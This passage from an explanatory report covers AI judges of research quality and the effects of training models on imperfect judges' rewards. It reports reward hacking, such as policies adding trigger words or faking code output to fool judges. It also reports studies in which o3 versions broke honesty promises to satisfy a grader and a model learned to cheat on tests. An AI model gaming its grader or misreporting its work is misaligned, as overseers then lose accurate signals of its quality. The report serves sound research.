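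### Unfamiliar methods and styles

Work can also be unfamiliar without containing a new idea. A mathematician may prove an expected result by an unusual route, and an author from another discipline may write up ordinary findings in an unusual way. A stronger AI system could do both. The measures of novelty don't distinguish such work from work that contains a new idea. The paper by Denk and Horstmann scored highly because of a new technique, but another could score just as highly for applying a standard technique to a new subject.

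There is little evidence on method or style alone. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that papers citing many different journals for the length of their reference lists were less likely to be accepted, even though novel combinations of journals improved a paper's chances. Papers that cite so widely may use methods unfamiliar to reviewers in any one field, but they may also lack focus.

Promotional wording in proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation was related to whether they were funded, while readability, length and concreteness had little or no relation to funding. *What Drives Paper Acceptance* (2025) found that reviewers rated papers with more recent references higher for empirical novelty but not for technical novelty. Reviewers may treat recent references as a sign of originality, or authors with newer ideas may have newer work to cite.

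These are all correlations, and none concerns a style reviewers found strange. A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to versions that present the same finding in a familiar or an unfamiliar form, or that support the same conclusion with one of two equally sound methods. The crowd workers' low ratings of reworded translations suggest that an unfamiliar form can lower the ratings of good work, but translation raters check a text against an original, which reviewers of research don't have.

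## When AI judges and human experts disagree about research

When an AI model and an experienced scientist prefer different research proposals, the scientist may be the weaker judge. Evaluators usually count the disagreement as the model's mistake because the scientist's choice is the only standard they have. Physicists who reviewed benchmark answers marked wrong rarely blamed the model, but a careful specialist can work out the answer to a physics question. No one can confirm which research proposal is better until someone does the research, and often the research doesn't settle it either.

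### A benchmark built from experts' preferences

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four people read each proposal. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

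The researchers often disagreed with each other about which of two answers to the same question was better. Before discussion, when one researcher preferred an answer, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion.

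Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited how often a single proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Scores from the other discussion pair favored the same proposal as that researcher 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 proposal pairs where one other person had scored both proposals.

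The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the most capable models on other tasks, scored close to chance. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

Some readers questioned whether the comparison with people was fair. One pointed out that the researchers had discussed and revised their judgments, while the models had answered alone. A member of the team accepted it would be more accurate to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but argued that a reasoning model can use extra thinking time in place of discussion. Another reader objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models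 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Another complaint was that AI companies could use the benchmark to improve their models' general research skills, which is an objection to building it rather than to its results.

The 53% agreement before discussion doesn't show that Fable 5 is a better judge than a researcher working alone. That figure covers all pairs of answers to the same question, including many of nearly equal quality, while the benchmark contains only pairs with a large gap in quality.

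### Reading a score of 60%

A perfect judge would probably score less than 100% on this benchmark, because some of the experts' choices must be wrong. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% between experts implies that p, the chance that an expert picks the better proposal, is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then agree with an expert 87% of the time, and a model that agrees 60% of the time would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

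The calculation fails if the researchers make the same mistakes. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and they may share opinions about which techniques are promising. If those opinions led them all to choose the worse proposal in 30% of pairs, they could agree with each other every time, while a perfect judge would match their labels only 70% of the time. New labels from researchers elsewhere would reveal a preference specific to this group, but not one shared by the whole field.

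Luck could also account for much of the variation between models. With 92 pairs, guessing produces a score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. The real margin of error is wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs. Fable 5's score is probably not pure luck, since it rose from 48% to 60% as the model reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when the model scored each proposal separately. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many pairs.

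Some of the disagreement clearly comes from flaws in the models' judging. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but, based on its overall score, on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

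A judge that can't tell the proposals apart should get about half the pairs right, so one that reliably gets 30% must be detecting something the experts care about and valuing it the opposite way. With 92 pairs, luck becomes an unlikely explanation once the score falls below about 40%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but bad at working out what its users want. Such a model might well predict researchers' preferences badly, but the description is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

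### AI reviews compared with those of paid experts

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared written reviews by AI and humans, and the results strongly favoured AI. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service Harvard developed to give academics comments on their drafts before they submit them to journals. It pays outside experts well and tells them to be thorough and constructive. The collection contained 134 reviews of 124 papers, written between 2019 and 2026. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

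Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with web access and a prompt written for AI. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews and preferred the AI review every time (Turner 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). Three former journal editors, who did not know that an AI had written one review in each pair, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

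GPT-5.5 and Claude come from different companies, so ordinary self-preference can't explain the result, but AI models may also favour text by other AI models. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage, as they did when only reviews of similar length were compared. The editors' verdicts are better evidence because they don't depend on an AI judge. If the 30 judgments were independent, editors like these would prefer the AI review between 70% and 95% of the time. A preference for AI prose may help explain why GPT-5.5 was unanimous when the editors were not, but it is unlikely to account for most of the result unless the editors share it.

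Rewriting changes a review's wording but not what it covers. An AI model first listed the topics relevant to each paper, such as its figures and tables, and GPT-5.5 then judged both reviews on those topics. This rewards a review with useful comments on every topic. A reviewer who found one fatal flaw and wrote about little else could score badly, even if an editor would find that review more valuable. The standard was reasonable here because rapidPeer asks for comprehensive comments, but a journal might want something else.

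Incorrect claims were also about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and the AI reviews cited no invented sources. This finding depends less on taste than the others, because anyone who understands the manuscript can check a reviewer's claims about it.

None of these results show whether AI reviewers rate papers too high or too low. The service told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner concludes that AI may already be able to do the part of reviewing that helps authors, but would leave publication decisions to an accountable editor.

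King and Worthington cite two earlier comparisons, one favouring human reviewers and the other favouring AI. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria. The two findings may be compatible, because a clear, well-organised review can earn high ratings while making fewer points. The journals and models also differed.

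AI reviewers can disagree with each other as much as with people. *Research Analysis* compares three AI reviewers that scored the same papers on a six-point scale. Their average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, and their scores for a paper differed by 2.4 points on average. Much of this difference comes from some AI reviewers scoring consistently higher than others, so an editor who used only one of the three might find that AI scores papers lower or higher than the human reviewers do, depending on which one the editor used.

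### Novelty

There is less reason to trust AI reviewers' judgments of novelty. King and Worthington, citing a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues, list failure to recognise or reward novelty among the known worries about AI reviewing. In March 2026 Turner and two co-authors proposed using AI to check papers for quality and consistency while people judged novelty and feasibility. Turner has since said, because of the Harvard results, that this division may be too conservative for advice to authors. But those results concern the quality of whole reviews, and a review can be excellent overall and still misjudge the paper's originality.

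*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in models' own research. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Choosing a question requires a sense of what would be new and worth knowing, so this result suggests that the weakness is real. This evidence is indirect, though, because a model could recognise a good question even if it couldn't think of one.

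Hindsight makes judgments of novelty hard to test. Some of the rapidPeer papers date from 2019, and Claude Opus 4.8's training data may include later work, so the model could underrate an idea that was original in 2019 but has since become common. It could also overrate a very recent paper, because a model that doesn't search the literature may give credit for an idea that others published after its training ended.

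### Finding out who is wrong

One way to test a judge is to plant an error in a sound paper. Augusteijn and colleagues did this with contradictory statistics, which had no detectable effect on ratings overall. The experimenter should also include the sound version, because otherwise a judge could do well by objecting to everything.

Withdrawn papers offer more natural errors. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a 2025 study in which Zhang and Abernethy used such papers to test how well AI models find critical problems. The leading reasoning models did best, but Zhang and Abernethy still recommended human oversight. An AI judge assessed the models' answers, so the results still depend partly on that judge's reliability.

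In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can settle whether a proof is valid. Someone first writes the proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the original theorem meant. The formal version may also fill gaps in the original, so an expert who rejected the original could have been right. A checker also can't assess whether the theorem is interesting.

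When no program can settle a disagreement, both judges can give their reasons and a third party can examine them. This works well when the disagreement is about a fact. In the discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might resolve. But 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and in those cases neither researcher was necessarily mistaken.

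*CMU Paper Reviewer* describes a benchmark of this type, in which expert scientists assessed every point in human and AI reviews. On the full reviews, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. Assessing each point separately also reveals differences that an overall verdict would hide. One AI reviewer made 4.7 points per paper with a precision (the share of points that met the standard) of 95.5%. Another made 18.6 points per paper with a precision of 57.6%. The second made more than twice as many good points, but also about eight bad ones per paper for the author to deal with. The third party has to be skilled enough to check the arguments, but not necessarily to come up with them.

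Later results can also show which judge was right, but they are expensive to get, and a good idea might still fail through bad luck. The 92 pairs were modelled on human proposals for four-month projects, each with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, carrying out both proposals in ten pairs would take 80 to 160 months of researchers' time and up to $1.2 million of computing.

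Citations are an easier outcome to measure. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* compared models' rankings of 38 machine-learning papers with how quickly the papers gathered citations, and found that leading models did about as well as some weaker ones. But a model could do well on this measure just by predicting what other researchers will like.

Experiments with short, measurable tasks avoid this problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Measured by the computing needed to reach the same score, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

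Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used benchmarks to compare methods for reducing faults such as deception in AI models. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 found better methods than 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results. Yet Opus 4.8 had scored no better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers would prefer. The agents could try a method, measure the result and try again, so they could succeed without being good judges of untested ideas. The results therefore don't prove that the researchers' preferences were wrong.

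## Training a stronger model on a weaker judge's scores

The AI agents that outperformed experienced researchers could run experiments and measure the results, but a model in training often has only a judge's scores to learn from.

### One step of training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one step of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the judge gives each one a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. To calculate each answer's *advantage*, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less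 likely.

Suppose the policy writes four answers. The first two are right, but the judge accepts the first and the third. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The step encourages one right answer and one wrong one, and discourages one of each, so on balance it doesn't favor right answers over wrong ones.

Over many steps, the averages matter. A right answer earns an average reward equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong answer earns 1 minus the true negative rate (TNR):

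expected reward difference = TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1

This quantity, the true positive rate (TPR) plus the true negative rate (TNR) minus 1, is called Youden's J. When an imperfect judge compares two systems, the gap it measures is the true gap multiplied by J. Zhou and colleagues measured a TNR of 0.68 for a weaker generator and 0.17 for a stronger one. If the TPR is 0.9 for both, J falls from 0.58 to 0.07, and the judge rewards the stronger generator's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones.

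Dividing by the standard deviation makes up for part of this loss, because rewards vary less when the judge accepts almost everything. If half the policy's answers are right, the difference in average advantage falls from 1.19 to 0.20, a factor of about six instead of eight.

Rad and colleagues also derived how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during training if the judge's errors are random:

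dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, and a poor judge only slows this down. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, it gets worse. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write code and flipped some of its rewards at random.

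In theory, then, a judge that is often wrong can train a policy that is almost always right, provided the policy sometimes produces right answers for the judge to reward. But the judge's errors slow learning, so the policy will be worse if training stops early. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Rad and colleagues' programming models scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With J at 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances.

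The judge's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on older systems' answers did worse on newer systems' answers, so a judge that works well early in the policy's training might become less accurate later.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

Real judges' errors often follow a pattern, and a model trained on their scores can learn it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the correct answers were known, they could give an otherwise perfect judge one specific fault at a time.

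In some runs, the judge accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open its answers with it. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, which left no differences to learn from, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate judge. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write text that looked like code, followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

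Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using the average true advantage of outputs containing the trigger, meaning the advantage a perfect judge would give them. Accuracy levels off if the trigger tends to appear in good answers, and collapses if the trigger is common and tends to appear in bad ones. A rare trigger that appears in bad answers usually disappears.

If a judge accepts well-presented mistakes, training on its scores can teach a model to make more of them. When Wen and colleagues trained small models on human raters' approval, the models became more convincing but no more accurate.

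Wrongful rejections did less harm. In one experiment, the judge rejected every correct answer written in English. Of the two policies trained, one switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that caused the English detector to misclassify its answers. Both learned more slowly at first but then improved.

A policy that gives up English for arithmetic loses nothing, because the answer is the same in Chinese, but giving up a new method can make a policy less accurate. Suppose a familiar method gives right answers 60% of the time and a new one 90% of the time. The judge never accepts a wrong answer, but it accepts 95% of the right answers from the familiar method and only 50% of those from the new one. The familiar method then earns an average reward of 0.57 and the new one 0.45, so training favours the worse method. The arithmetic experiments did not test this case, but the policies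 in them did learn to avoid whatever the judge rejected.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the errors of real judges during training. A 7-billion-parameter policy answered medical and scientific questions, and a judge checked each answer against a list of requirements. At regular intervals, the researchers took the requirements the judge had just begun to credit and asked three leading models whether the answers met them.

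When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions at the first check and 65% at the last. The policy was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without meeting the requirements. A typical error by the judge was to accept an answer that met only one of two conditions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

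On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained on the stronger judge's scores kept improving. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker of the two judges but not clearly weaker than the policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate at which the judge wrongly gave credit rose by about the same amount, so larger policies did not seem to exploit the judge more.

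Tests on fixed sets of answers can miss this problem. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a small model to check mathematical answers. The checker did well on a fixed test, but when it supplied the rewards for training another model, that model learned to fool it and training eventually collapsed. Without the extra training, the same small checker was less accurate on the test but did not cause a collapse.

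### Reward-model overoptimisation

Training a policy for too long on a judge's graded scores can also make its work worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels, then trained policies on those models' scores. As training went on, a policy's score from the reward model it trained on kept rising, while its score from the gold standard rose, peaked and fell.

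The researchers measured progress by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much the trained policy's output probabilities differ from those of the original policy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start. A developer who watches only the training score would see no sign of the peak.

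Larger policies were not especially vulnerable to overoptimisation. They started out better and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies, and the gap between the two scores was similar. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original, a common safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

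Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a policy without a separate reward model. Overoptimisation can therefore happen even without one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model's accuracy on the best outputs largely determines the result. If so, training on a weaker judge's scores would suffer, because weaker judges tend to have the most trouble telling excellent work from good work.

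### Larger judges and more accurate judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of the judge and the policy separately. The task was creative writing, which has no answer key. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the reference judge, to predict which of two stories written by Reddit users for the same prompt had more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled nearly 22,000 more pairs, and five smaller models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to make the same choices.

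Each smaller judge came in two versions. A direct judge named the better story, while a reasoning judge wrote out its reasoning first. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters learned from these judges' choices. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO made the policy more likely to write stories like the preferred one. The reference judge measured the policies' progress with Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead usually means winning about 64% of the time.

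Larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Trained with direct judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 with a judge of the same size, 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Larger policies also did better with the same 4-billion-parameter direct judge, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1736. A stronger policy can therefore learn well from a weaker judge's scores, though a better judge would probably help it more.

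At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges on pairs of human stories, but policies trained on their scores were usually worse. The table shows how much higher a policy's peak rating was with a direct judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Advantage of the direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
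| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Accuracy was also a poor guide to which checkpoint of a single judge would train the better policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a better policy after 250 steps of its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300 steps, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

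With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding, because they measured distance from the original policy rather than training steps, and a larger policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps.

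The main caveat is that the reference judge was itself a direct judge from the same model family, Qwen3, so it may share the smaller direct judges' preferences and favour the policies they trained. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, nearly an even split. The direct and reasoning judges were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the reasoning judges' results.

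High ratings didn't guarantee good writing. When a 4-billion-parameter direct judge trained a policy of the same size, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its highest-rated point in training began with the same line.

### Why an accurate judge can teach badly

A judge's accuracy depends on whose work it scores. For *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of data from the policy they would later judge and from a standard collection of other models' outputs. A separate reward model supplied the ground truth. The table also includes an artificial judge that ranked every output correctly but gave most of them similar scores.

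| Judge | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the standard outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on the standard outputs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Correct ranking, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The third judge does much better than the first on the standard outputs but worse on the *on-policy outputs*, which are the ones it will have to score. In these experiments, training on the scores of judges that did well only on the standard outputs worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

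*Reward variance* measures how far apart a judge's scores are for the outputs the policy is likely to produce. If the scores are nearly equal, training changes the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the limit.

When the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the judge with the perfect ranking raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate judges. Compressed scores can therefore slow training even if the judge ranks every pair of works correctly. The less accurate judges had the greatest advantage early on, and in longer runs the true reward with them levelled off sooner and could fall. Compressed scores can't explain the results of Raychev and colleagues, though, because their judges only chose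 between stories.

A wrong score can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, divided reward errors into harmful, harmless and helpful ones:

- **Harmful errors** include giving bad work a higher score than the best work. A middling score for bad work can also do harm if it is above the policy's current average, because the policy may settle for that kind of work.
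- **Harmless errors** include most wrong scores that are already below the policy's average, since training discourages such outputs anyway. Wrong scores on very improbable outputs also have little effect.
- **Helpful errors** include underrating mediocre work. If the policy produces mediocre answers far more often than excellent ones, an accurate judge will first reinforce the mediocre ones, and the policy can get stuck there.

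In one experiment, a small model had to follow two instructions at once. If it found one much easier and got half marks for following either, it sometimes learned only the easier one. It could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both.

A harsh judge can therefore still train a model well if it recognises the best output, but underrating that output is harmful. The result for improbable outputs is only partly reassuring about new methods. A policy that rarely tries a method would learn it slowly even from an accurate judge, so a wrong score makes little difference at first. Over a longer run, the wrong score could determine whether the policy comes to use the method more often.

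The theory covers simplified policies and is hard to apply to real judges. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy score to ignore errors that are probably harmless. The adjusted score was usually better at predicting which reward model would train the best policy, but the correlation remained below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### A judge with a steady bias

A constant bias has no effect on GRPO. If a judge scores every answer 0.05 too low, the group's average is also 0.05 too low, and the advantages stay the same. A bias that changes during training or applies only to some answers is more dangerous.

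Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward. They first adjusted the estimates using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be right. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using scores from the judge, which did not see the correct answers.

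The judge slightly undervalued the policy's work. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers over all 100 training steps, with no sign of reward hacking. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% it reached when trained with the answer key.

A policy trained on random rewards reached only 72.8%, so the improvement came from the judge. This check matters because random rewards raised one earlier Qwen model's score on the same test by 21.4 points, as Gupta and Joshi report. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped that model.

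The bias reversed on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems that it mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The researchers had adjusted the judge on problems of mixed difficulty, so its probabilities were too high for this harder set. The resulting policy scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

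The judge, based on a 27-billion-parameter model, was far stronger than the policy, so the study doesn't show that a weaker judge's bias would stay as steady. The researchers' company built the judge, and most of the comparisons rest on a single training run for each reward.

### Strong students and weak teachers

The best-known case for optimism is *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found this consistently in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, although the strong models usually performed much worse than they did when trained on correct labels.

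Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model can already do many tasks, so the labels only have to indicate which one to do. Suppose a weak teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative, gets 80% right, and makes random mistakes. The simplest rule that fits most of the labels is the correct one, and a student that learns it will beat the teacher. But if the teacher always labels sarcastic praise as positive, a capable student can learn that mistake too. The researchers therefore also tried a training method that encourages the student to keep its own confident answers when they conflict with the teacher's labels.

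Later theoretical work gives reason for cautious optimism. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's errors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies how the student's earlier training contributes, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how the student can learn from its own outputs.

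Mistakes that a student model can easily reproduce do more damage than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Burns and colleagues trained their student models to copy labels for a fixed set of examples, which limits what their result implies for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own outputs, so training can move it towards the ones that the judge gets wrong. A teacher whose labels are good enough to copy could therefore still be a poor source of rewards.

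### Models that learn to please their grader

A policy can find a judge's errors by trial and error, but a capable one might reason about what the judge rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes such reasoning more likely, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

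The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then attempted a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. If the model ignored what its grader rewarded, the first copy would have no reason to break the promise more often than the second.

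A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless questions of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use, although this trend was stronger in some tests than others.

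The documents described the grader's preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can work out a weaker judge's mistakes unaided. In the arithmetic experiments, rare habits that lowered accuracy usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them, but a model that predicted the judge's errors could adopt such habits deliberately instead of finding them by chance.

Exploiting a flawed judge may also make a model more likely to look for whatever its grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. A judge that keeps accepting faulty work could therefore teach a model to seek out its grader's preferences, including on tasks where it has never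 cheated before.

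## Aids that help a weaker judge

Retraining a judge on newer outputs, as Singh and colleagues did, restores some of its accuracy, but the judge may still be weaker than the system it judges. A developer can also keep the same judge and either help it or correct its scores afterwards.

### Reference answers

The simplest aid is a *reference answer*, a solution that the judge compares with the one under review. The judge then only has to decide whether the two answers agree, rather than solve the problem itself.

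In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 questions written by financial professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Experts marked six models' answers, and five of those models also served as judges. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

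| Questions that GPT-4o itself had answered | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

When given an expert's answer, GPT-4o judged almost as well on questions it couldn't answer itself as on those it could. The experts had the same reference answers when they marked, which may have raised their agreement with GPT-4o a little.

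A reference must be correct, but it can come from a model. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as the experts' references on questions it had answered correctly. When Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' references to make them wrong, the judges rejected many correct answers and accepted few wrong ones. Even without such edits, 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

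If nobody has a checked reference answer, the judge can write its own. Lin and colleagues had each judge answer the question first, then use that answer as the reference when marking another model's work. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, this beat ordinary judging only when the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly, and the threshold probably differs on other tasks. When the judge's own answer is wrong, the method also makes it reject correct answers, which lowers stronger systems' scores the most.

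*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what they already believed. This can help when the reference is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule such references and grade the answer correctly. But a weaker judge with a false belief might also overrule a correct reference.

References also work badly when good answers can differ. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9% on 500 pairs of questions and answers. Part of that gain was automatic, because a correct answer repeated the reference. On summaries, where many versions are acceptable, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when it had a reference, although the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

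### Critiques and debate

A judge who can't find a mistake may still recognise it when someone points it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method based on this called *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

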